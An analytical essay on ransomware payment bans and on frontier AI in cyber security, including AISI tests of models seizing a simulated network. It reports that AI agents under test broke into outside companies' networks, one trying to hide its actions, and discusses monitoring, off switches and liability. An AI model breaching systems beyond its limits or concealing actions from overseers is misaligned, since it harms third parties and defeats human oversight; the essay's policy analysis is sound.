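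Clare O'Neil, then Australia's home affairs minister, said the government would consider outlawing ransom payments (TechCentral, 2022). In January 2023, in the third of a series of essays on the breaches, Martin called for "serious policy work" on ransoms. He had argued in the second that digitisation "privatises public risk like never before". Medibank is a good example, because its security failure exposed the medical details of people who had no say in it. It is also about the easiest case for a ban, because a ransom would have bought only a criminal's promise.

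The British Library is a harder case. An affiliate of the Rhysida gang attacked it in autumn 2023 and leaked 600 gigabytes of stolen data when the Library refused to engage, according to Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to help others*. Martin wrote in January 2024 that the most important thing to find out was why services were taking so long to restore. Shostack + Friends' *The British Library's Incident Review* quotes his forecast that an incident this severe was "likely in each of the next five years".

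Many systems were too old for the Library to restore, so it had to rebuild or replace them, and Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) puts the cost at more than ten times the original ransom demand. Some catalogues were still missing about two years after the attack, according to City AM's opinion piece *The British library is in crisis*. Paying the ransom would not necessarily have saved 90 per cent of the money, because a decryption key would not have made the old systems safe to run again. But the case shows how much refusing to pay can cost an unprepared organisation, and a ban would force every victim it covered to refuse.

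Martin made his best-known intervention in The Times in March 2024, two weeks after police took down the LockBit gang and one week after it resurfaced. He argued that governments urgently needed to work out how a ban could succeed, and likened paying a ransom to financing terrorism. Schwartz highlighted a qualification that many readers missed: "Note: I said how to make a ban work." Martin did not think countries were ready for a ban tomorrow, but complained that "we're not trying to get ready either".

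### The objections

Martin called many of the arguments against a ban "terrible", according to RUSI's *UK floats ransomware payout ban for public sector*. The most careful ones came a month after his article, when the eight co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group run by an American think tank, published *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024). The task force's biography of Martin lists him as a member of its steering committee.

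The co-chairs of the Ransomware Task Force accept that a ban could eventually reduce crime, because the criminals want profit, but they think a ban under present conditions "will likely worsen the harms" to victims and society. The task force instead proposes 16 milestones for governments and companies, which could either prepare for a ban or make one unnecessary. This position is closer to Martin's than it appears in public debate, because he also wants preparation first. However, he treats the ban as the goal, while the co-chairs would be glad to do without it. RUSI brought the two sides together in a 2024 debate, *Should the Government Ban Ransomware Payments?*, with Martin, MacColl, the task force co-chair Jen Ellis and Tom Keatinge, who studies financial crime.

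The co-chairs worry that most organisations are still not ready to recover from an attack, and that a small firm that can neither pay nor recover may close. Martin's answer is to set up a support framework before any ban. Edgar reports in *Paying Cybercriminals?* that it could include financial help for organisations that cannot recover. This is the right kind of answer, but it would be a big undertaking. MacColl told the joint committee that there are "no flashing blue lights" for most British victims, who cannot ask the NCSC or the police to get the criminals out of their networks. At the same session, Sadie Creese, a professor of cybersecurity at Oxford, warned MPs and peers not to underestimate the resources needed to support every victim.

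Critics also expect victims to pay secretly despite a ban. The Next Web's *Fresh call to ban ransomware payments divides cybersecurity experts* (2024) points out that the gang could then blackmail the victim over the illegal payment as well. Martin dismissed as "nonsensical" the idea that company directors would knowingly break the law. He is probably right about most directors of large British companies, but a ransom can be paid without them knowingly breaking the law. MacColl pointed out that foreign companies own much of Britain's critical national infrastructure and could pay from a country where it is legal. Reed, in *CISA director says banning ransomware payments is off the table*, describes "data recovery" firms that claim to unlock files but secretly pay the gang and bill the customer. A director who hired one might not know that it had paid a ransom.

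A related fear is that victims who have paid, or might want to, would stop telling the authorities about attacks. Martin rejected this too, for much the same reason. But in Australia, where paying is legal and reporting the payment is compulsory, many businesses still don't report. They would be unlikely to become more open if paying were a crime.

Hospitals are the hardest case. Creese told the committee that a strict ban could put lives at risk if essential systems stopped running, although she did not rule one out. Money for recovery does little for a patient who needs treatment this week, so Martin's support framework would have to include emergency technical help, spare systems or an exemption. The drawback of an exemption is that criminals would know which victims can still pay. Paying also does not reliably lead to a quick recovery, as the 34 per cent figure suggests.

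Martin's comparison with terrorism supports a ban in principle more than in practice. At the same hearing, Lord Robathan asked whether the government could stop him paying a ransom if someone kidnapped his son. MacColl said no, "unless it was to a terrorist", and Kelly Butler of the insurance broker Marsh said the same exception applied to sanctioned entities. So the law already forbids some desperate people to pay. But those rules apply to named groups, whereas Martin's ban would cover payments to any ransomware gang, including unidentified ones.

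The United States is another obstacle, since a ban in Britain alone would leave most of the gangs' income untouched. At the 2024 Oxford Cyber Forum, Martin interviewed Jen Easterly, then head of the US cyber defence agency CISA. The Record's *‘I don’t see it happening’* reported from the event that she thought a ban impractical "within our system in the U.S." She put more hope in getting manufacturers to sell software with far fewer vulnerabilities. Martin would agree with that aim, but achieving it will take years and won't help an organisation running old systems now.

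Some supporters of a ban suspect their opponents' motives. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the objections came from people with an interest in selling cyber security services, and included himself in his criticism of the industry. The co-chairs did include people from CFC and the security company Palo Alto Networks. But commercial interest doesn't predict who takes which side, since Martin has also advised Palo Alto Networks and is a managing director at Paladin, an investment firm linked to an institute where another co-chair worked.

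### What the government plans

In January 2025 the UK government opened a consultation on three measures. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, these were a ban on ransom payments by the public sector and critical national infrastructure, a duty on other victims to notify the authorities before paying, and compulsory reporting of attacks. Central government departments were already banned from paying. In July 2025 the government said it would go ahead, but it had yet to settle much of the detail.

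The government announced a narrower package on 3 December 2026 in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The journalist Alexander Martin noted in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) that the duty to notify before paying appeared in neither the announcement nor the minister's statement to Parliament.

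| | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban | Public sector and critical national infrastructure | The same |
| Other victims | Notify the authorities before paying, and they may block it | Disclose a payment afterwards |
| Reporting attacks | All victims, within 72 hours | Medium and large organisations, within 72 hours |
| Help for victims | A support package, still to be designed | £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use NCSC services |

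None of this is law yet. The government intends to legislate through its National Security Bill, so as of early December 2026 a council or power company may still pay a ransom unless sanctions or terrorism law forbids it. The ban will also cover attacks in which criminals steal data without locking it, and organisations that disobey will face fines, according to Zorz (2026) in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*.

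Martin wanted to find a way to stop organisations in general from paying ransoms. The government's plan starts with those whose failure would harm the public most, including the hospitals that make his proposal so difficult. The £90 million is for smaller businesses, most of which will still be free to pay. Schools and hospitals under the ban more urgently need a way to recover, but the announcement offered no dedicated fund for that.

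### Would a partial ban deter criminals?

In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), MacColl argues that most ransomware criminals are not choosy and says he can't see them taking a limited British ban into account.

Suppose gangs attack 100 organisations and 30 of them pay £1 million each, for a total of £30 million. The government then bans 20 of the 100 from paying. If those 20 would have paid at the same rate as the rest, the gangs lose six payments and their revenue falls to £24 million.

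Whether a 20 per cent fall in revenue matters to the gangs depends on their costs. At a profit margin of 98 per cent, the 100 attacks cost £0.6 million, so profit falls from £29.4 million to £23.4 million. Even if costs were half the original revenue of £30 million, the gangs would still make £9 million. They would lose money only if their original margin was below 20 per cent.

This assumes that the gangs keep attacking the same organisations. If they can tell which 20 cannot pay, they may attack 20 others instead, and their revenue would return to £30 million. The ban would then protect the organisations it covers at the expense of everyone else. Even that protection is less likely because the government says that, for security reasons, it will not publish a full list of critical national infrastructure. Criminals can easily recognise a school or a hospital, but they may not know that an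 obscure supplier is on the list.

The real effect on the gangs would probably be smaller still. Participants in a RUSI workshop in early 2025 thought British victims were probably a single-digit percentage of the world's total. If British victims supplied 5 per cent of a gang's income, a 20 per cent cut in their payments would reduce its income by 1 per cent. Some public bodies already refuse to pay, so banning them from paying would not reduce the gangs' income.

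The arithmetic therefore supports MacColl on deterrence, but the ban may still be justified on other grounds. MacColl himself told the committee that public bodies should not hand taxpayers' money to criminals, and that a ban might push organisations to invest in their defences.

MacColl also thinks it would probably take a full ban to make criminals "sit up and take notice", which supports Martin's broader proposal. In the example, a full ban would eliminate revenue if everyone obeyed it. But at a 98 per cent margin, a single secret payment of £1 million would more than cover the cost of all 100 attacks, so the ban's effect depends heavily on how many victims comply. A full British ban would have to work mainly by persuading gangs to avoid Britain. Gangs can at least identify British victims more easily than victims on an unpublished list.

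### Evidence from places that restrict payments

In April 2022, North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying ransoms or even communicating with the attackers. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told Cybersecurity Dive that publicly reported attacks on those bodies had not slowed. This fits MacColl's prediction, but the evidence is weak. Attacks may have been rising faster in other states, and a count of attacks does not show whether criminals earned less from them. Liska opposed bans when he said this. By early 2024 he had changed his mind because nothing else was working, although he still expected a ban to cause a short-term rise in attacks.

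Australia considered a ban after the Medibank hack but chose to require disclosure instead. Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have had to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. By December that year, 66 had reported one, according to Wotton Kearney, an Australian law firm. The maximum fine for failing to report, A$19,800 according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups*, was small next to a large ransom. Michelle McGuinness, the national cyber security coordinator, said that payment remains legal to allow for "life or death scenarios" in critical infrastructure.

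Britain's sanctions rules already make some ransom payments illegal, and the government has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Yet the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026, as Alexander Martin notes. Either victims have rarely broken the rules or the authorities have rarely detected it.

Fewer victims seem to be paying even without a ban, though nobody can be sure how many still do. Butler told the joint committee that the share of victims who paid in Marsh's claims data had fallen from 68 per cent in 2019 to 23 per cent in 2024. According to the insurer Coalition, 44 per cent of Australian victims in Coveware's case data paid over roughly the same period, and the share fell each year. Survey figures are much higher. Two press reports on Martin's Times article put the share of British victims who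 paid at 64 per cent and 82 per cent. Marsh's figure is probably low for the country as a whole, because insurers require decent security before selling a policy.

A lower payment rate may not mean that criminals earn less, since they can attack more organisations or demand more money. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis firm, estimated that they took a record $1 billion in 2023. Still, the trend complicates Martin's case for a ban. If most victims already refuse to pay because they are better prepared, a ban would disrupt fewer of them than it would have in 2020. But those who still pay probably have the fewest alternatives, and they would need the financial help he proposed in 2024.

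## Frontier AI and cyber security

In June 2025 Martin talked to Computer Weekly about whether AI would change the current situation, in which ransomware gangs do great damage with fairly ordinary tools and governments hold most of the really dangerous ones. He had just presented a paper on the "Digital Security Equilibrium", his explanation, based on three conditions, of why cyberspace has seen plenty of harm but no catastrophe.

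- Computer systems that could kill people if they failed, such as air traffic control, tend to have fail-safes.
- The most dangerous capabilities stay with the most capable actors, who usually think about escalation.
- Advanced code that can do harm can normally do some offsetting good as well.

Martin thought AI put at least the last two in doubt. He said it would "massively lower the cost and other barriers to entry" for doing something disruptive, though he did not expect "magic new tools", such as a red button that brings down planes. He worried most that new actors would get hold of potent capabilities. He was more hopeful about defence. Criminals scan for vulnerabilities to exploit them and defenders scan to fix them, and he thought this had to work out in the defenders' favour. He said it was too early to tell who had the advantage overall.

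Frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, then improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of what hackers might do with it, and OpenAI soon took a similar step. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that act on computer systems with little step-by-step human direction, had broken into another company's network during a test. On 29 July Martin published *From Frenzy to Freakout*, subtitled "AI and the New Wave of Cyber FUD", his first newsletter essay since the British Library one in January 2024. He wrote three more by 10 September.

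In the last of them, *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), he complained that people were confusing two questions. One is what malicious hackers can do with the new models and whether anyone can defend against it. The other is how much of a threat comes from agents that humans fail to control.

### What malicious hackers gain

Martin accepted in September that AI had made hacking tools more potent, but he called the evidence that attackers had used them to damaging effect "incredibly thin". Security specialists had feared a "vulnpocalypse", a dangerous period between the arrival of Mythos and that of better security, but Martin thought it might never come. Some security teams were instead complaining of "vulnerability slop", a pile of AI-discovered bugs that they felt obliged to fix although most hardly mattered. He cited Marcus Hutchins and other security researchers for the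 view that cost and access still held attackers back, and he credited the AI companies with releasing Mythos-class models carefully. He also warned that the situation might change, because he considered these models a step change in capability.

One of his sources was a report from RUSI, where he is a fellow. He summarised it as finding that AI was not transforming cybercrime. This is plausible because ransomware gangs already get in with stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, and a cleverer break-in does not make victims more willing to pay. But a gang that relies on known weaknesses could also use a cheap tool to find them in many more networks, and a report on cybercrime up to the summer of 2026 cannot rule that out.

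News reports from later in September support his account of the harm. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The evidence from October was less clear. The news site Axios reported that banks were seeing far more AI agents accessing accounts, and Japan's government thought attackers there might have used AI. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, criticised commentators who combined such reports to raise alarm, and a statement that an attack "may involve AI" is weak evidence of what AI added.

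Martin thinks well of how the companies handled Mythos, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called Anthropic's warnings a modern FUD strategy, in which a company advertises its product by stressing how dangerous it is. The institute compared the warnings with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a far weaker model. Martin was the more generous of the two, although he has spent years attacking FUD. Later tests suggest that the danger was real. It is less clear whether careful release explains the lack of harm, since criminals who do well with stolen passwords may have had little need of Mythos.

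### The NCSC's argument that AI favours attackers

The NCSC, Martin's old organisation, has been more pessimistic. On 21 September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's program gets a clear signal because the break-in either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defenders often have no equivalent sign of success. Their mistakes can also do much more harm than a failed attack does to the attacker, because they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off staff or stop the business. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

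This is a good reply to Martin's 2025 example. Scanning may be equally useful to both sides, but the attacker can act on the result at once, while the defender has to repair something that people are using. WannaCry showed how slowly many organisations install fixes that already exist. If AI helps software makers produce more fixes, their customers will have more to install. But Chismon's argument is about how freely each side can automate, and Alexander Martin notes that the NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, a system that would use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical national infrastructure. Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

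In November the NCSC's chief executive warned that AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were likely by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported that the centre thought China was probably the best equipped to carry them out. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the attacks could include AI-powered malware for ransomware. The warning is a forecast, and Martin's remark about thin evidence concerned the past, so the two do not conflict. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find, which is close to what Martin has argued about underinvestment since 2016.

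### The December network test

The best measurement of what the models can do came on 1 December from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy.

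| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

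Of the two obstacles Martin named in September, cost now looks small. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would come to $16,800, which a gang hoping for a single large ransom could easily afford. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer should not get the same help. If the safeguards hold, access remains a real barrier, which gives some support to Martin's praise for careful release.

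That barrier may not last long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls, and AISI's reporting suggests that such models trail the best ones by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open-weight models to gain comparable hacking ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, it was smaller than most company networks, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. In its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British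 company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. Defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone is monitoring the network and responds in time.

Martin was describing harm up to September, while AISI was measuring the models' ability in November, so he could have been right about the harm even if the models were already very capable. But his reassurance depended partly on two obstacles. One has shrunk, and the NCSC expects the other to weaken within about a year. His 2025 worry about powerful tools reaching new actors has held up better than his September optimism about cost.

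### The summer's runaway agents

The other question is about loss of control, when agents act outside the limits their developers or operators set. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that similar intrusions had happened during its own tests, and in early August AISI took responsibility for an agent that had breached GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

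Nobody had been watching the agents in real time, and it was unclear whether an observer could have stopped them. Martin's response on 5 August, *Control. Ownership. Perspective.* (2026), therefore began by calling for every tester to monitor agents as they work and to be able to switch them off. AISI promised both, and he praised it for being more explicit than the two companies. Anthropic later undertook to make tests disconnected from the internet its default. In a satirical newsletter on 2 September, *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026), Martin pointed out that malware researchers had been doing this for some 15 years.

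Martin also urged calm. He said the testers had removed the normal safety features, the conditions were unlikely to recur outside a test, and the real-world harm was "negligible; arguably it is zero". In the same weeks, he wrote, Iran seemed to have come very close to disrupting the water supply in Minnesota, in an attack that did not involve AI and that the British media barely noticed.

The comparison is fair as a complaint about news coverage, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument about harm. He says the water kept running in Minnesota, and China's implants in American infrastructure have disrupted nothing, yet he treats both as warnings of what could happen. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network without doing damage may be a warning too. The main difference is that Iran and China are hostile, which is a good reason to put them first but a weaker reason to treat the agents'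 intrusions as almost insignificant.

By 10 September Martin sounded more troubled. Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, had told him in an online discussion that he was more worried about misalignment and "the AIs themselves" than about cybercrime. The consultancy Booz Allen was announcing that "the model is now the attacker". Martin was cautious about accepting this view, and linked to an August article in which The Economist argued that fears of AI-induced Armageddon were overdone. But if the view was even remotely right, he wrote, it would be "insane" for people to have more to fear from their own models than from hostile states and criminals.

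### Who should answer for an agent

Martin thinks the incidents mainly raise a question of legal accountability. In August he proposed the Watling Principle, which he named after Jack Watling, a military researcher at RUSI. Watling had said that a commander who bombs a building full of civilians by mistake is responsible for the deaths, and is just as responsible if he sends in a swarm of robots that kills them. Martin applied this to civilian life, arguing that every agent has an owner who is responsible for what it does. He argued that Western governments had already treated states this way when they blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, although neither had meant to cause such wide damage.

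He also compared AI agents to badly behaved small children, whose parents have to set boundaries and in most countries are liable if they fail to. English courts, though, generally hold parents liable only for their own carelessness in supervising a child, so a victim has to show what the parents did wrong. One of the main questions a liability law would have to settle is whether the victim of an AI agent should also have to show what its owner did wrong.

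The mention of Babylon in the September essay refers to the code of Hammurabi, who ruled there almost four thousand years ago. The code prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house collapsed and killed its owner. Martin had linked to an account of the code in his satirical newsletter, where he described its principle as accountability for the products and services you provide. The newsletter mocked people for treating the summer's incidents as a cyber security problem when the AI companies were simply choosing whether to apply a very old rule.

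The analogies with Hammurabi's builder and Watling's commander lead to different laws. The builder is liable because he made the house, while the commander is liable because he gave the orders, whoever made the bomb. When OpenAI tests its own agent, the same company fills both roles. AISI, however, was running models that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed, and Martin held AISI responsible. A shop might buy a customer service agent from a software firm that built it on a frontier lab's model. If the agent broke into a supplier's network, the commander rule would make the shop liable, although it probably understands the technology least and could do least to prevent the accident. The builder rule would make the software firm or the lab liable for uses it could not see. A workable law would probably divide the liability, and would need companies to keep records good enough for a court to trace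 what the agent did and on whose instructions.

Martin admits that applying his principle widely will be "fiendishly difficult", and he wants the labs to help. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had published an open letter in late August warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Martin complained that frontier AI companies kept writing letters asking other people to deal with the consequences of what they build. He wrote that their next letter should set out a realistic framework for legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace.

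The labs know better than anyone which records an agent can keep and which limits it can stay within, so a draft from them would be useful. But they would also have an interest in shifting liability to their customers, so governments should treat the draft as technical evidence and decide for themselves who is liable.

### The case that alignment is the problem

Many AI safety researchers would say that a focus on liability misses the most worrying part of the incidents. They would see agents that attack strangers to finish a task as evidence that developers have not achieved alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Martin favoured a more mundane explanation in his newsletter, quoting a Turing Award-winning AI scientist who compared the OpenAI incident to a plane crash after someone had told the autopilot to fly into the ground and removed the safety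 mechanisms.

Removing the safeguards explains why the agents were able to attack, but it explains less well why they did things their operators clearly did not want. Martin himself noted that AISI's agent had tried to conceal some of what it did. He wrote that agents behave like small children because "they don't understand what they're doing".

An agent that hides some of its actions is at least responding to what its operators would object to, so the concealment looks more like a failure of alignment than like a child's ignorance. This is not proof, since the agent might only have been copying the way human hackers cover their tracks.

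The disagreement matters most for Martin's practical advice. Monitoring and an off switch work well against an agent whose mistakes are visible, but less well against one that hides what it is doing, and a more capable agent would presumably hide it better. Liability is also limited. It gives a company a strong reason to prevent accidents, but its engineers may not know how, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. But the labs might spend more on alignment if they had to pay for its failures, so people who think alignment is the problem also have good reason to support Martin's proposal.

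Before any of the incidents, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a position between these two in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that developers can make a model safe through alignment alone, and they propose safeguards in the system around it, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, monitoring it and halting it automatically when something goes wrong. They also give developers and the organisations that deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Their position is close to Martin's but focuses more on engineering. It fits the summer's incidents, where basic precautions were missing, but it too depends on the controls still working when an agent tries to get round them.

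### States that use AI agents

Brianna Rosen, an Oxford colleague of Martin's who used to work at the White House, took Tidy's worry further. Western states are starting to use more AI in their own cyber operations, as a recent Trump administration directive encourages, and she thought they might be unable to control it. Martin wrote in September that her comment and Tidy's had left him "very troubled".

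The Watling Principle began as a rule for military commanders, so in theory it fits states better than anyone else, but governments have few ways to enforce it against each other. Blaming Russia for NotPetya did not repair Maersk's computers, and a Western government whose AI agent spread into foreign hospitals might not admit the agent was its own. Martin's older case for restraint addresses Rosen's concern more directly, because it is about tools that escape the people who launch them. The National Cyber Force would also find it harder to promise predictable, controllable tools if one of them was an agent that chose its own route to the target.
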